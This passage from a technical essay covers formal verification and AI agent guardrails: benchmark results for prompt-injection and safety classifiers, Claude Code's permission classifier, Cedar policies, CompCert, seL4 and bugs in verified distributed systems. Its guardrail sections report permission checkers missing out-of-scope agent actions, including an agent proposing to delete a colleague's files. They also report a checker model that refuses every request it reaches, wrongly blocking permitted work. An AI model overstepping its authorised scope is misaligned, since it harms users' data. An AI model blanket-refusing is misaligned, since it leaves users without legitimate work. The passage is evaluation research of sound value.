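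Guardrails built for this task do better. Zheng and colleagues' own 4-billion-parameter model, StepGuard, reached 96% accuracy on the prompt-injection calls, compared with 94% for GPT-5.4. When they let it block calls in two simulated environments with planted instructions, the average attack success rate fell by 77%, while the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points. In a third environment, where users made harmful requests, the agent's score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the share of harmless tasks it completed also fell, from 71% to 53%.

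Results on chat safety would be a poor guide for a community choosing the "best-practice" agent guardrail that Proof-of-Guardrail relies on. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general language models and 7 specialised guardrails on more than 1,000 tool-calling records covering 12 kinds of risk. The general models consistently did better. Performance correlated strongly (0.79) with skill at handling structured data, such as the format in which agents write tool calls, and hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

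Some failures are hard to detect by checking tool calls. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a set of 580 scenarios, the stronger agents' most common mistake was omitting a required tool call. A guardrail that runs only when an agent makes a call has nothing to inspect when the call is missing. The benchmark's own guardrail recovered 19.9% of the agents' failures with a false positive rate of 0.5%. That is a useful gain with very little disruption to legitimate work, but about four in five failures remained.

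### When nobody has stated the rule

Coding agents now use such checks every day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users before running a risky command. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers. In this mode, a classifier inspects each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. OpenAI describes a similar feature in Codex, where a separate agent decides whether a requested action may leave the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex normally works.

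Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, swapped a clearly dangerous command into one permission prompt. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage. But users in general approve 97% of permission prompts, so the comparison is probably about right.

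*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a very different result for the same classifier. Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 routine tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded every action that went to the permission checker. For each task, the benchmark lists the objects the agent may change, and an action is out of scope if it affects anything else. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 and Codex's approved 78 of 84. All three also blocked some permitted actions. Statistically, the checkers were no more likely to block an out-of-scope action than a permitted one.

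Both results can be right. The vendor's commands were obviously dangerous, while most of the out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' tasks were wrong only because of an unstated rule. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale files from a range of experiments without saying whose files. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own, but the agent proposes deleting a colleague's as well, and the checker allows it.

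Using a more capable model as the checker did not fix this. Codex and Qwen Code still missed at least as many actions as before. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second, more careful stage of checking, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

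Adding one sentence to each request to state the missing rule worked much better. On the same recorded actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false blocks fell to 2% or 3%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rule stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Yang and colleagues derived the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so these figures apply to users who state the rule perfectly, which few will do.

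These are mostly failures of the third of the four statements from the start, because the specification did not capture what the user wanted. An execution proof for the checker would still have been genuine for every deletion.

### Cedar: a proved evaluator for written rules

One response is to write the rules in a formal language and have an ordinary program enforce them. Cedar is an open-source language from AWS for this purpose. A Cedar policy permits or forbids a kind of request based on who is asking (the principal), what they want to do (the action), what they want to do it to (the resource) and other facts about the request (the context). The evaluator returns "allow" if at least one policy permits the request and none forbids it, and "deny" otherwise. The same request with the same policies always gets the same answer, which isn't guaranteed with a language model.

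*Cedar* (2024) describes modelling the Cedar language in the proof assistant Lean and proving important properties of its design. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) lists six properties. The first four describe how the evaluator reaches its decisions, including the rule that a request is denied if any forbidding policy applies. To save time when there are many policies, Cedar can evaluate only those that matter for a request, and the fifth property guarantees that this gives the same decision as evaluating them all. The sixth concerns the validator, a program that checks policies before use. If the validator accepts a policy, evaluating it will never cause a type error, such as comparing a number with a word.

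These proofs are about the Lean model, but the implementation that AWS released is in Rust. Its developers use differential testing, running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the answers. The Rust code is therefore tested against the model but not proved correct.

The author of the policies has to supply everything specific to the application. A shortened version of an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* shows how this can go wrong. A shop's agent may give a discount on orders of 50 items or more, except on limited-edition products. Somebody then adds a condition to the exception, the part after `&&`:

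```
permit (principal, action == Action::"BulkDiscount", resource)
when   { context.input.quantity >= 50 }
unless { context.input.limitedEdition
         && context.input.quantity > 200 };
```

The new condition narrows the exception, so the policy now permits more, even though the condition looks like an extra restriction. Before the edit, Cedar would have denied a discount on 73 limited-edition items. Now it allows the discount, because 73 is not more than 200. The evaluator is correct both times. If the shop meant to stop discounts on large orders of any kind, or to tighten the rule, it has written the wrong policy, even though every property proved in Lean still holds.

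AWS's Cedar Analysis tool would catch this surprise. It translates policies into mathematical formulas and compares the old set with the new one, which here shows that the new set is more permissive for discounts. It can also find a policy that permits everything, or one that can never apply because it requires a customer to be in two tiers at once. It cannot determine whether the shop wanted the change, because a shop that had decided to allow limited-edition discounts on orders of up to 200 items would have made the same edit.

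A policy's decision also depends on the facts it receives. In AWS's design, the customer's tier comes from a signed credential that the language model cannot alter, but the model writes the tool call that supplies the quantity and product type. Cedar can reject an out-of-bounds quantity, but if the agent mistakenly omits that a product is a limited edition, Cedar will correctly apply the policy to a false description of the order.

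### Rules for agents in practice

AWS now sells Cedar as a control for agents in AgentCore, its platform for running them. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the control's full release in March. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools, and the Cedar evaluator checks each call that passes through. The gateway also keeps the agent from seeing tools that the policies would always deny. AWS promises in its documentation that policies are enforced "regardless of how the agent is implemented" for every action that goes through the gateway, but this guarantee doesn't cover tools that the agent can reach another way.

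Administrators can describe their rules in plain English and have a language model translate them into Cedar. The validator and Cedar Analysis then check the result and send errors back for correction. This should remove policies that are contradictory or refer to tools that don't exist. The checks could still pass a consistent, valid policy that differs from what the administrator meant, so a person has to read the translation.

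Models that decide an agent's permissions can also make errors. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that read a task and choose which permissions the agent should get. RoBERTa-large, a small model the researchers trained for the job, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, which would have made those tasks fail. Claude Haiku did so in 11%, but it granted more unnecessary permissions.

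Many rules can't be expressed in a permission language. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined how many of the security rules that developers write in a file of standing instructions for Claude Code correspond to a permission control that the product could enforce. An automatic classifier estimated 16.6%, but human annotators found that only about a third of its matches were real, so the true share is well below that. A control can block a command or a file path, but enforcing "never commit secrets" requires checking what a file contains. The rule that an investment agent must not mislead its customers is even harder to express as a permission.

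Rules and language models therefore suit different parts of an agent. A Cedar policy can cap the size of an order exactly, and a user with an execution proof could read the policy to see what the cap was. A model can roughly judge whether the advice that came with the order was misleading. From an execution proof for that judgement, the user can learn which model made it, but then has to look up how often that model is wrong.

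### What a proof adds to an imperfect guardrail

Jin and colleagues argue that proofs would let honest developers back up their claims, and let users reject false ones and compare agents. The accuracy figures strengthen the first part of this argument, because a published recall of 0.54 or 0.96 is no use to a customer if the operator has switched the guardrail off.

Suppose a share *q* of operators who advertise a guardrail are not running it. If the guardrail has recall *R* and a share *u* of replies are unsafe, making all operators run it would stop, on average, *q* × *R* × *u* of all replies from doing harm. With Llama Guard's figures from ToxicChat and an invented *q* of one in five, that is about 25 unsafe replies stopped per 1,000 replies. If only 1% of replies are unsafe, it is about one. Nobody has published a good estimate of *q*, so the size of the benefit is hard to settle, but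 a proof can never prevent more harm than the guardrail itself does. If a guardrail catches no prompt injections, proving that it ran prevents none, however many operators cheat.

A proof would also not stop an operator from making accurate but misleading claims. The operator could truthfully advertise that every reply had passed a verified safety check even if, on traffic like ToxicChat, about one in eight released replies was unsafe.

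A proof that covers the whole guardrail, including any model it uses, would help users compare agents because it identifies an exact version that anyone can download and test. Users could then rely on published error rates instead of developers' descriptions, but they would need error rates for work like their own. On the F1 scores above, PolicyGuard beats AgentDoG by 27 points on written policies and loses by 64 on agent trajectories, so neither guardrail is better in general. Comparisons also go out of date. An attestation for an agent that still uses Llama Guard 3 would verify as easily today as in 2024, and the user would have to know that better guardrails had appeared.

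## CompCert and seL4: errors outside the proof and assumptions about the machine

A measurement or a zkVM proof identifies a compiled binary, so a person who has read a guardrail's source code still depends on the compiler. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved it correct with the proof assistant Coq. By its theorem, if CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program never does anything the C standard leaves undefined, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source.

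The second condition matters because the 1999 C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, including signed integer overflow. If a program does any of these things, the compiler may produce any code at all, and the theorem does not apply. Reading past the end of an array is also undefined, and attackers often exploit it. A guardrail with that mistake in its source could still have it after verified compilation.

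### Random tests of eleven compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so they used differential testing, as Cedar's developers do. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results, and compared the checksums of the global variables that each version printed. If one checksum differed from the rest, the compiler behind it was probably wrong. This works only if the C standard gives the program a single meaning, so Csmith has to avoid undefined behaviour, which accounts for most of its complexity.

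The team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Most of the reports were about GCC and LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. The table shows where those bugs were.

| Stage of the compiler | GCC | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Front end (reads the source) | 0 | 10 |
| Middle end (optimises the program) | 49 | 75 |
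| Back end (produces machine instructions) | 17 | 74 |
| Unclassified | 13 | 43 |

CompCert also had bugs. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to the result of a logical test. That result is always 0 or 1, so the comparison should be true, but the compiled program evaluated it as false. CompCert had treated the comparison as unsigned instead of signed, which turns −1 into a number above four billion. This mistake and five others like it were in front-end code that the proof didn't cover.

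Two further bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which didn't limit the size of a number that must fit into 16 bits. CompCert therefore produced instructions with numbers that were too large, and the assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected them.

The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, although they had designed Csmith mainly to find bugs in that stage of a compiler. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end, partly in response to their reports. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors, even after about six years of processor time.

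CompCert lacked some features of C, and Csmith's programs contained no strings or floating-point arithmetic, so the comparison with GCC and LLVM isn't exact. But Yang and colleagues say that TCC, a small compiler that does very little optimisation, is much buggier than GCC or LLVM, so simplicity alone doesn't explain CompCert's result, and the proof is the likelier explanation.

### Layer by layer through CompCert's trusted computing base

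*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews everything that CompCert's theorem assumes without proof, in the official version and two modified versions.

Monniaux and Boulmé first consider bugs in Coq itself. Its users have found about one critical bug a year, and some of these made it possible to prove a false statement. Such a bug would damage CompCert only if CompCert's developers triggered it by accident, failed to notice, and so accepted a faulty optimisation that went wrong too rarely for tests to catch. They think this is highly unlikely and report no case of it.

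The next layer is extraction, in which an unproved tool translates CompCert from Coq into OCaml, an ordinary programming language. Few other large projects use this tool, so it gets little testing. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no extraction bug that had led CompCert to produce wrong code.

Axioms are statements that Coq accepts without proof, and a careless one can let it prove any theorem. For example, a programmer who wants to declare a natural number below 10 might type 0 instead of 10. No natural number is below 0, and Coq can derive anything from that contradiction. CompCert's three general axioms of logic are known to be safe. Most of its other axioms name OCaml functions, such as the one that decides which values to keep in the processor's registers, and CompCert does not rely on that function's output being correct. There were no bugs here either.

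The bugs occur where the formal model has to match something outside it. The C standard is written in English, so CompCert's developers had to write a formal version of the language, along with unverified code that converts source files into it. Monniaux and Boulmé count two bugs in this conversion step, which they call elaboration. One affected a program with two arrays of the same name, a global one of 3 bytes and a local one of 4. Where the program needed the size of the local array, CompCert used the size of the global one and reserved too little space.

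Most of the bugs were at the other end of the compiler. The verified part of CompCert produces a list of instructions in memory. Unverified code then expands some of these into several simpler instructions and prints the result as text for the assembler. Much like a shim layer, this code sits between the proof and the real machine.

One of the modified versions, for a processor called the KVX, had a bug in this printing step. The processor's "and" instruction sets each bit of the result to 1 if both input bits are 1, and its "nand" instruction does the opposite. When the list contained "nand", the printing code wrote "and", so every bit of the result was wrong. The assembler could not detect the mistake because "and" is a valid instruction. The theorem was still true because it described the list, which was correct. CompCert uses "nand" only for an unusual pattern in the source, so the bug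 went unnoticed until the developers compiled randomly generated programs.

The official version had similar bugs. It printed the arguments of some rare arithmetic instructions in the wrong order. On four kinds of processor, it sometimes produced wrong code for copying a block of memory.

A few bugs were in the descriptions of the processors. Some instructions overwrite a register as a side effect, and several descriptions left this out. Apparently no compiled program went wrong, because CompCert never kept anything important in those registers. But a developer could have added a common optimisation that stored important values there, proved it correct against the faulty description, and ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code even though every proof was valid.

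Code compiled by CompCert must also follow the same conventions as code from other compilers, such as what fills the upper half of a 64-bit register that holds a 32-bit number. Nobody has formally checked that it does. CompCert also falsely assumes that a request for memory always succeeds, though no known optimisation relies on that assumption.

None of the problems were in the verified parts. Monniaux and Boulmé put the number of bugs in CompCert releases "many orders of magnitude" below that of ordinary compilers, though some of that difference is probably due to CompCert having fewer users to report bugs. They recommend testing the printing code systematically and checking the processor descriptions against real processors. They note that academics pay far more attention to axioms and extraction, where nobody had found any bugs.

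### What the proofs of seL4 cover

The developers of seL4 chose not to rely on CompCert, though it might seem the obvious compiler for a verified operating system written in C. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, who leads the kernel's design, as explaining that CompCert's proofs and seL4's use different logics, and that nobody can be certain they assume the same meaning for C. The combination could therefore fail even if each proof is valid. The seL4 team instead uses an ordinary compiler and automatic tools that prove the compiler's output matches the source. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, this works on two processor families, ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V.

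seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware. Other programs, including most device drivers, run on top of it with limited permissions. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, report a proof about its 8,700 lines of C, which they checked with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The proof establishes that the C code behaves only as an abstract specification allows. It follows that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, provided that the assumptions hold. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of new tools, whereas designing and writing the kernel took 2.2.

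Researchers later proved the security properties of integrity, meaning that a program cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality, meaning that it cannot learn another program's information without permission. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, announced that it had finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

The specification can still differ from what programmers expect. They learn what each system call does from the kernel's English reference manual. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, points out that nobody had proved that the abstract specification has the properties the manual describes. Sison's team has nearly finished such proofs for a few cases, including a call that has to wait for another program. They found no earlier kernel verification that covered a call of that kind.

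### 160 bugs, then none

The developers found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 before verification began in earnest and 144 during it. The first 16 were found when students used the kernel in projects and when developers adapted it to another processor, which Zhao (2015), in *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels*, describes as testing. Nobody had tried to find all 160 by testing, so the figures don't show that testing misses nine bugs in ten.

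They also leave out the stage before work on the C code, when the team proved that a detailed design matched the abstract specification. That proof led to about 500 changes in the two documents, about half of which concerned bugs in the design or algorithms.

Many of the 144 errors were simple slips that could still crash the kernel or make it insecure. For example, the Arm interrupt controller returns 0xFF (255) when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the code checked for that value, but in one place it checked for zero.

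The seL4 project says that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009, despite more than 15 years of testing and real use. Nor has anyone found a breach of integrity in verified code since that proof was finished.

The kernel also has optional features that the proofs don't cover, which allow a comparison within the same project. The release notes for seL4 14.0.0 (2025) describe a critical bug in unverified support for virtual machines on x86 processors. It could crash the whole system and had been there since version 4.0.0. The notes for seL4 16.0.0 (2026) describe another critical bug in the same area, which could let an attacker run code with the kernel's full privileges. Virtualisation is complicated, so the developers might have made more mistakes there anyway, but zero defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code is hard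 to explain without the proof.

### What seL4 assumes about the machine

The table gives the main assumptions on the project's public list, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Area | What the proofs take for granted |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct. |
| Hardware | The processor works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it. |
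| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly, and they do not affect what the kernel does. |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it into a correct starting state. |
| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to behave normally. |
| Devices | No device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. |
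| Information channels | The hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak. |

In 2009, the seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. Automatic proofs about the compiler's output have since removed that assumption for the processors they support. The project says that the low-level code that remains unverified has had thorough manual review. It also says that small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers.

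Errors outside the proof can be serious. seL4 16.0.0, released in July 2026, fixed two defects that affected verified versions of the kernel on Arm. The first, which the developers rated critical, had been present in every earlier version. The kernel could carry out a cache operation on memory that was no longer available, which crashed the whole system. The second was a failure to keep one processor register separate when the kernel switched between programs. Neither defect contradicts a theorem, because the proofs assume that cache operations and switching between programs work correctly. But the first shows that a verified version of seL4 could crash, despite the claim that it "can never crash".

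### Meltdown and Spectre

The last assumption in the table is false, as the project acknowledges: "We know this not to be the case." This assumption affects only the confidentiality proof.

Processors gain speed partly by keeping recently used data in small, fast memories called caches and by predicting which instructions they will need next. One program's activity can therefore change how long another program's work takes, even if the two share no memory. The second program's timing measurements can then be used to infer something about the first, which is called a timing channel. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two kinds of attack that used such effects to read data that memory protection should have kept secret.

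seL4's confidentiality theorem did not cover these attacks because its hardware model does not describe how long anything takes. The theorem rules out leaks through the parts of the machine that the model describes, such as the contents of memory. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) write in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* that the verification "has no concept of time" and so cannot support any claim about timing channels.

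The problem extends beyond seL4. Sison explains that caches and similar features lie below the traditional interface between hardware and software. That interface defines what each instruction does but has never defined how long it takes, so a processor could behave exactly as its manual describes and still leak secrets. More care with the proof would not have helped, because the processor's description lacked the information the proof needed.

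The developers first responded by adding defences for x86 processors in seL4 9.0.0, released in April 2018. The Meltdown defence kept the kernel's memory separate from that of ordinary programs. The default Spectre defence protected the kernel, but users had to turn on further options to stop programs from attacking each other. The seL4 release table lists both defences as unverified.

As a longer-term response, Ge, Yarom and colleagues argued in *Time Protection* (2018) that an operating system kernel should prevent leaks through timing just as it prevents leaks through memory, and they built a version of seL4 that tries to do so. It gives programs that must not influence each other separate parts of the larger caches. The kernel can't divide the smaller caches and prediction hardware, so it clears them whenever it switches programs. It then waits until a fixed time before starting the next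 program, because how long the clearing takes could itself reveal something.

This reduced the leaks, but the x86 and Arm processors in the study had no instruction for clearing many of these components, and some channels were impossible to close. Ge and colleagues concluded that hardware makers would have to promise more than they do now. Researchers at ETH Zürich, working with the seL4 group, have since built an open RISC-V processor with the missing features, including an instruction that clears everything inside a processor core and then waits for a set time.

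As of July 2026, Sison and colleagues were still working on a proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks on such hardware. The proof will assume that the new instruction clears everything it is supposed to. That is far more specific than assuming that no timing channels exist, and engineers can test it on a real chip. The confidentiality proof that Proofcraft finished in August depends on the project's existing assumptions, so it does not cover timing.

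## Three verified distributed systems and their sixteen bugs

CompCert and seL4 each run on one machine. A distributed system is a group of machines that work together by exchanging messages. Its programmers have to allow for machines that crash and a network that loses, repeats or reorders messages. A proof about such a system starts from a formal description of how the network and disks behave, and the shim layer has to make that description true.

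Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems to see how well verification works in practice. *IronFleet* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, 2015) presents a verified library from Microsoft Research that runs copies of a service on several machines, so that the service survives if some crash. *Verdi* (Wilcox, Woos and colleagues, 2015) presents a framework for verifying distributed systems in Coq, and its main product is a verified server that does much the same job. *Chapar* (Lesani, Bell and Chlipala, 2016) presents verified key-value stores, which are simple databases that keep one value under each key. These stores hold copies of their data on several machines.

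IronFleet uses MultiPaxos and Verdi uses Raft, two well-known protocols that let a group of machines agree on a single order for all requests. Each machine then handles the requests in that order. The goal is *linearizability*, which roughly means that the group behaves like a single machine that handles one request at a time. Chapar provides a weaker guarantee, *causal consistency*, in exchange for speed and availability. Under causal consistency, a user who can see an update can also see every earlier update that it depends on. If Alice uploads a photo and then posts a message about it, anyone who can see the message can also see the photo.

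### Where the bugs were

Fonseca and colleagues read the code, specifications and documentation, noted what each system assumed, and looked for assumptions that were false. For testing, they wrote a *fuzzer*, a tool that makes the network and disk misbehave in ways the operating system allows, for example by delivering a packet twice. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs that other people had found in unverified systems. They spent more than eight months on the search and tried especially hard to find mistakes in the protocols. They did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verification tools.

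The researchers found 16 bugs: 11 in shim layers, 2 in specifications and 3 in verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols. Half of the bugs were in Verdi, although one of the researchers, Xi Wang, had co-written it.

| Place | System | What was wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shim | Verdi | Expected a whole request in one read | Server crashes |
| Shim | Verdi | Did not protect the characters that separate commands | One request runs as several commands |
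| Shim | Verdi | Expected every log entry on disk to be complete | Server cannot restart |
| Shim | Verdi | Erased the old snapshot before saving the new one | Data loss |
| Shim | Verdi | Took any error in opening a snapshot to mean there was none | Data loss and wrong answers |
| Shim | Verdi | Had too small a buffer for large packets | Server crashes |
| Shim | Verdi | Assumed packets could be any size | Server stops answering |
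| Shim | Verdi | Ran out of stack memory on a long list | Server crashes |
| Shim | Chapar | Applied duplicate packets again | Breaks causal consistency |
| Shim | Chapar | Expected the network to deliver every packet | Clients see old data |
| Shim | Chapar | Left part of a failed message in a buffer | Corrupt data |
| Specification | IronFleet | Did not require each request to run only once | A server that repeats requests passes |
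| Specification | Chapar | Contained an assertion that was always true | The check proves nothing |
| Tools | IronFleet | Missed the message that the prover had crashed | Any program passes |
| Tools | IronFleet | Mishandled an interruption | Unchecked files count as verified |
| Tools | IronFleet | Came with the wrong libraries | Prover does not start |

The developers confirmed all the problems, though IronFleet's did not regard the one in their specification as a bug.

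### Requests in pieces and packets that arrive twice

Verdi's clients send requests over TCP, which delivers bytes in order but doesn't mark where one request ends and the next begins, so one read from the connection may return only part of a request. Verdi's shim tried to decode the result of each read as a whole request. When the result was only a fragment, decoding failed and the error crashed the server. The shim should have collected bytes until it had the complete request.

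Verdi's proof was still valid. *Compositional and Automated Verification of Distributed Systems* (Wilcox, 2021) states that the proof depends on the formal description of the environment covering everything the real environment can do. Hawblitzel and colleagues had pointed out in 2015 that Verdi's Raft server, unlike IronFleet's library, had no verified code for converting messages to and from bytes. Mistakes in that conversion caused both the crash and the bug that let a client slip extra commands into a request.

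Chapar's servers send one another updates over UDP, a simpler protocol that can lose packets or deliver them twice. In the model of the network behind Lesani and colleagues' proof, a message disappears once a server has applied it, so no server can apply the same message twice. Chapar's shim did nothing to make that true. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case where it matters:

1. Client A stores "NA" under a key, then replaces it with "Request".
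2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key.
3. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update to the server that client C uses. The server applies it again, which turns "Request" back into "NA".
4. Client C reads "Reply" under the second key and "NA" under the first.

C can see the reply but not the request that prompted it, which is what causal consistency is supposed to prevent.

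Lesani and colleagues verified two main algorithms, and by their published definitions only the second has this weakness. The first accepts an update only if it is the next one due from its sender, so it would reject an old copy. The second, which was faster in their tests, checks only that the server has received everything the update depends on, and an old copy passes that check. Both proofs are valid because duplicates never arrive in the model. The paper lists the match between the model, the real network and the shim among the things a user has to trust. Chapar's developers similarly replied to the bug report that causal consistency holds if communication works as it does in the model.

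A single lost packet could cause a different failure, leaving Chapar's clients with old data indefinitely. A server holds back any update that depends on a missing one, and the shim never resends the missing update. Chapar's model allows for lost messages, and losing one never makes the store inconsistent. The theorem guarantees that updates never appear before the updates they depend on, which remains true even if the store stops showing new updates.

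### Crashes and limited memory

Nine of the eleven shim bugs could make a server crash or hang, which is a serious failure for systems that keep several copies of a service so that it stays available. Neither Verdi nor Chapar was intended to prove *liveness*, meaning that the system eventually does something useful, such as answering a request.

Three of Verdi's bugs appeared when a server had been offline and needed to catch up. After it had missed about 200 requests, the packet of missing entries was too big for its buffer, and the server crashed. At about 2,500 missed requests, the packet was too big to send, and the leader, the server that coordinates the others, stopped answering clients. Once both bugs were fixed, Fonseca and colleagues found that a server more than 500,000 requests behind could make the leader run out of stack memory and crash.

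The function that ran out of memory and crashed a server came from verified code, which Coq had translated into OCaml. Its proof covered the list it should return but not the memory needed to build it. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim bug because the failure occurred in the software that runs the verified code. Their claim that they found no bugs in the protocols is still accurate.

IronFleet had no shim bugs. It had the fewest unverified components of the three, and its developers had proved that every message fits into a UDP packet. However, it could not restore its data from disk after a crash, so it lacked the kind of code in which three of Verdi's bugs occurred.

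### Two specifications that required too little

Suppose a client sends a server a request to add one to a counter. The server does so, but its reply gets lost. The client can't determine whether the request arrived, so it sends it again. Servers usually number each client's requests so that they can detect a repeat and avoid adding one twice. Programmers use the term *exactly-once semantics* for the guarantee that a repeated request takes effect only once.

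IronFleet's server handled repeated requests correctly, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled that protection by changing seven lines of code, and the altered server still passed verification. They also combined IronFleet's specification with that of its example application, a counter, and proved in the verification language Dafny that a single operation could leave the counter in any state. IronFleet as released would not have miscounted for this reason, but a programmer could later break the protection by accident, and verification would not catch the mistake.

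The developers confirmed that their specification did not include exactly-once behaviour and said they had known this. They understood linearizability not to include it, and said an application that needs it can discard duplicates itself. In response to the report, they added a comment to the source code explaining the omission.

Hawblitzel and colleagues are consistent in their position. They describe the specification as "simply linearizability" and explain that the system must give the same outputs as one that runs the application on a single machine. If a single machine has no rule about repeats and receives "add one" twice, it adds two. By contrast, *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency*, by Lee, Park and colleagues, describes a mechanism that makes operations linearizable by running each one exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues call the lack of an exactly-once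 guarantee a bug because applications generally expect it and can give wrong results without it.

Both sides agree about what IronFleet's developers proved but disagree about whether "linearizability" describes it well, and a proof assistant can't settle that. The IronFleet paper also says that correctness holds despite duplicated packets. This is true of the formal specification, but a reader could easily take it to mean that a duplicated request has no effect.

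The main part of the specification is only 85 lines long, which Hawblitzel and colleagues say makes it easy to inspect. Yet Fonseca and colleagues write that they did not notice the omission at first, even though they were looking for gaps. Readers naturally check whether each line of a specification is right, but a missing line is much harder to notice.

The other specification bug was a plain mistake. Chapar can also verify client programs, and in one of its examples, Bob's program reads Alice's post and then her photo. If the post says she has uploaded a photo, the program should check that the photo is not empty. The code instead checked that the post was not empty. It did so only after confirming that the post said "Uploaded", so the check could never fail.

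Chapar's verifier correctly reported that no run of the program would violate the assertion, but no run would have violated it even on a store that had lost the photo. The paper prints the right assertion, and *POPL 2016 Artifact* (Lesani, Bell and Chlipala, 2016), a guide to the accompanying code, identifies the faulty program as the paper's photo example. Someone who read only the paper would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The mistake probably didn't hide a bug in the store, because the separate proof about the store implies that Bob would see the photo. But the check on Bob's program added no evidence that he would, and the developers agreed to correct the mistake.

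### A verifier that approved everything

IronFleet's developers used a build tool called NuBuild, which passes each source file to Dafny. Dafny relies on Z3, an automatic prover, for much of the reasoning. NuBuild reads Dafny's printed output, stops if it finds an error, and otherwise produces the finished program.

If Z3 crashed, Dafny printed two messages. The first was its usual summary, which counted the errors Z3 had found but not the crash itself. The second reported the crash. NuBuild stopped parsing after the first message, found no errors there and treated the file as verified. It would even accept a program that asserted something false.

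Fonseca and colleagues noticed this because another bug triggered it. The IronFleet package contained a 64-bit version of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 could not start. The build still succeeded, took roughly as long as usual and showed no warning. A temporary shortage of memory could have had the same effect on a correct installation. NuBuild can also spread its work over many machines, so a few files might have gone unverified without anyone noticing. The fix was to look for the crash message first.

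The third tool bug was similar. If a user interrupted verification on Linux or macOS, Dafny reported that the files had passed, but here it did not produce a finished program.

These failures show that a claim of verification depends on someone having run the tools properly. An execution proof would not reveal such a failure, because rebuilding the same source code could produce the same measurement whether or not Z3 had started.

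None of the three bugs was in the part of the tools that reasons about proofs. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that verifiers fail safely by reporting an error whenever anything unexpected happens. They also recommend giving the tools false statements before each important build, to confirm that the tools reject them.

### Testing what the proofs assume

The researchers combined their tests into a toolkit called PK (Panacea Kit). To test Verdi's shim, PK leaves out the verified code and connects small test programs directly to the shim. These programs check that messages and log entries remain intact while the fuzzer interferes with the network and disk. Testing the shim alone is much easier than testing the whole system, because the verified code is usually the most complicated part.

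PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the function that ran out of stack memory, the assertion that was always true and the mishandled interruption. The researchers developed PK from the bugs they had already found, so this figure doesn't show how many unknown bugs it would find in another system.

For specifications, they suggest *negative testing*, in which a tool breaks a program and checks whether the verifier rejects it. Their tool changes Dafny code at random by altering part of a condition, preventing an update to a data structure or removing a statement. If the broken program still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement that the original code met.

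The researchers tried this on three of IronFleet's functions for handling requests. On average, the tool needed 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to disable the protection against repeats in a way that still passed verification. The search can be slow because IronFleet describes the protocol and the implementation separately, and the tool has to make matching changes in both. A developer also has to choose which functions to test and judge the results. A good specification need not require code that only makes a program faster.

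Negative testing can find a guarantee missing from the specification only if the program already provides it. If IronFleet's developers had forgotten about repeated requests altogether, the tool would have had no protection to remove.

### A few hundred lines

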